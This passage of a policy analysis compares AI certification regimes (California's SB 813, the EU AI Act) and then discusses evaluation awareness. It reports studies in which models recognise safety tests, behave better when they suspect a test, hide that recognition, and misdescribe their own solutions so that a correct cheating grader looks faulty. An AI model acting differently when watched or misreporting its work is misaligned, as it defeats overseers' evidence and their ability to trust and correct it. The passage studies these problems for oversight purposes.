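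A developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a substantially modified model, but the outside audit is annual. If a developer changes a model in February and the auditor comes in December, the public depends on the developer's own account for ten months. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, but people harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act. They would have to rely on general law, as presumably would anyone suing a careless auditor.

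California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed a market of licensed private regulators in 2019.

The bill's design resembles Germany's system of approved self-regulation bodies, in which a state authority supervises the assessors instead of rating each product. The bill left the choice of testing methods largely to the bodies, so one of them could have proposed AI judges. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's designation if it lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete. That power addresses changes in the assessor, though a certified model can also change. With several bodies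 to choose from, a developer could have taken a rejected model to another one, which would have served as a kind of appeal but also tempted the bodies to compete by being lenient.

The EU's AI Act uses the older system of product safety law. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring software, the provider does this assessment itself. A notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by the state, must assess certain biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's usual approval procedure. The general-purpose models behind chatbots do not need a conformity assessment, but providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them.

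On the other points, the EU text is more complete than the American ones. Notified bodies' decisions must be open to appeal. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning in use and the provider specified the changes in advance. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability, and they are fully responsible for subcontracted work. The Act does not address whether they may use an AI model as a judge. A body that did so could hardly blame the model for a wrong certificate, but it would have no official standard for the judge's accuracy.

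### When a model recognises the test

All these schemes assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI published the results in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. The underlying report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

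Other developers' models can recognise tests too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models may also recognise a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed this more often (in 11% of interactions).

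Recognising a test does not bias the result if the model behaves the same either way. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 10% otherwise. If it recognises 96% of tests and mistakes 20% of real use for a test, the certifier will measure a violation rate of about 1.4%, while the real rate is 8.2%. Testing ten times as many cases would make the certifier more confident in the wrong figure. But if the model also suspected a test in 96% of real use, the two rates would be the same. So the 96% figure from AISI's tests is worrying mainly if the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently.

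Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

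Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little, but telling it what the test measured improved its performance, and naming a false purpose made it worse. The effect of naming the purpose may explain why peralice's result differed, because the line in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

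A certificate could therefore be too lenient or too strict, depending on what the model predicts the certifier wants to see. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that models' awareness of being evaluated undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that this awareness will become harder to detect as models get better at hiding it. Keeping the prompts secret does not solve this. A chatbot may recognise an AILuminate prompt as a test even if it has never seen that prompt before, because few real users open a conversation with a neatly worded request for bomb-making instructions.

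To look for signs that a model is aware of being tested, Anthropic has an investigator examine each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far that awareness shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness is linked to a concrete choice. cheema objects that these scores do not show whether the choices became better or worse. The scores also depend on another AI judge, whose errors would need measuring too.

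More realistic tests are one remedy. AISI built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployments, and Hsu and Arnesen compare tests with real use. This comparison gives a certifier better evidence, but it requires records of real conversations, which only the developer has unless it shares them.

### Who argues for AI assessors, and who doubts them

Evaluators who favour AI judges point out that people cannot read enough answers. Grading one chatbot on AILuminate means judging 12,000 answers, which would take 600 hours of work if three people spent a minute each on every answer. That is feasible for one important release, but much less so for weekly updates to dozens of models. Ghosh and colleagues accept that human labels are usually the best available, but say that people cannot label every answer at this scale and seldom give repeatable judgments.

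Experts are also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with new models before release than they used to, while computing costs rise. A tool like Petri lets an expert get more done in an hour. But it doesn't give testers more time before release, and a developer could use the time saved as a reason to give outside testers even less.

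Human review can also be unreliable, because a model's explanations can mislead the reviewer. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions and the grader was right, so a rushed reviewer might have overruled a correct verdict.

The strongest technical objection comes from AILuminate's own developers. Ghosh and colleagues call it an "intrinsic dilemma" that the judge has to be better at telling acceptable answers from violations than the system it grades. They reply that this is possible on a narrow task, since MLCommons knows every prompt in advance and can train its judges solely for that task. This is convincing for AILuminate's fixed questions but less so for an auditing agent that generates new situations, because nobody can prepare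 the judge for them. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own adds to the concern.

Conflicts of interest affect human assessors as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is an outside assessment by METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR disclosed this and said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. The reviewers also worked from the company's report alone. Replacing them with an AI model would not have given anyone more access or removed the veto, and it could have made the conflict worse if Anthropic had also chosen the model and written its instructions.

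Finally, people may disagree about what the AI judges should look for. MLCommons compares its work to car crash tests, which helped make safe cars common. A crash test has a physical result, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer to a suicidal user is acceptable takes judgment. MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to examine such answers because ordinary labellers may miss what makes one dangerous. AI judges that learn from ordinary labellers can match their labels perfectly and still approve answers that a psychiatrist would reject.
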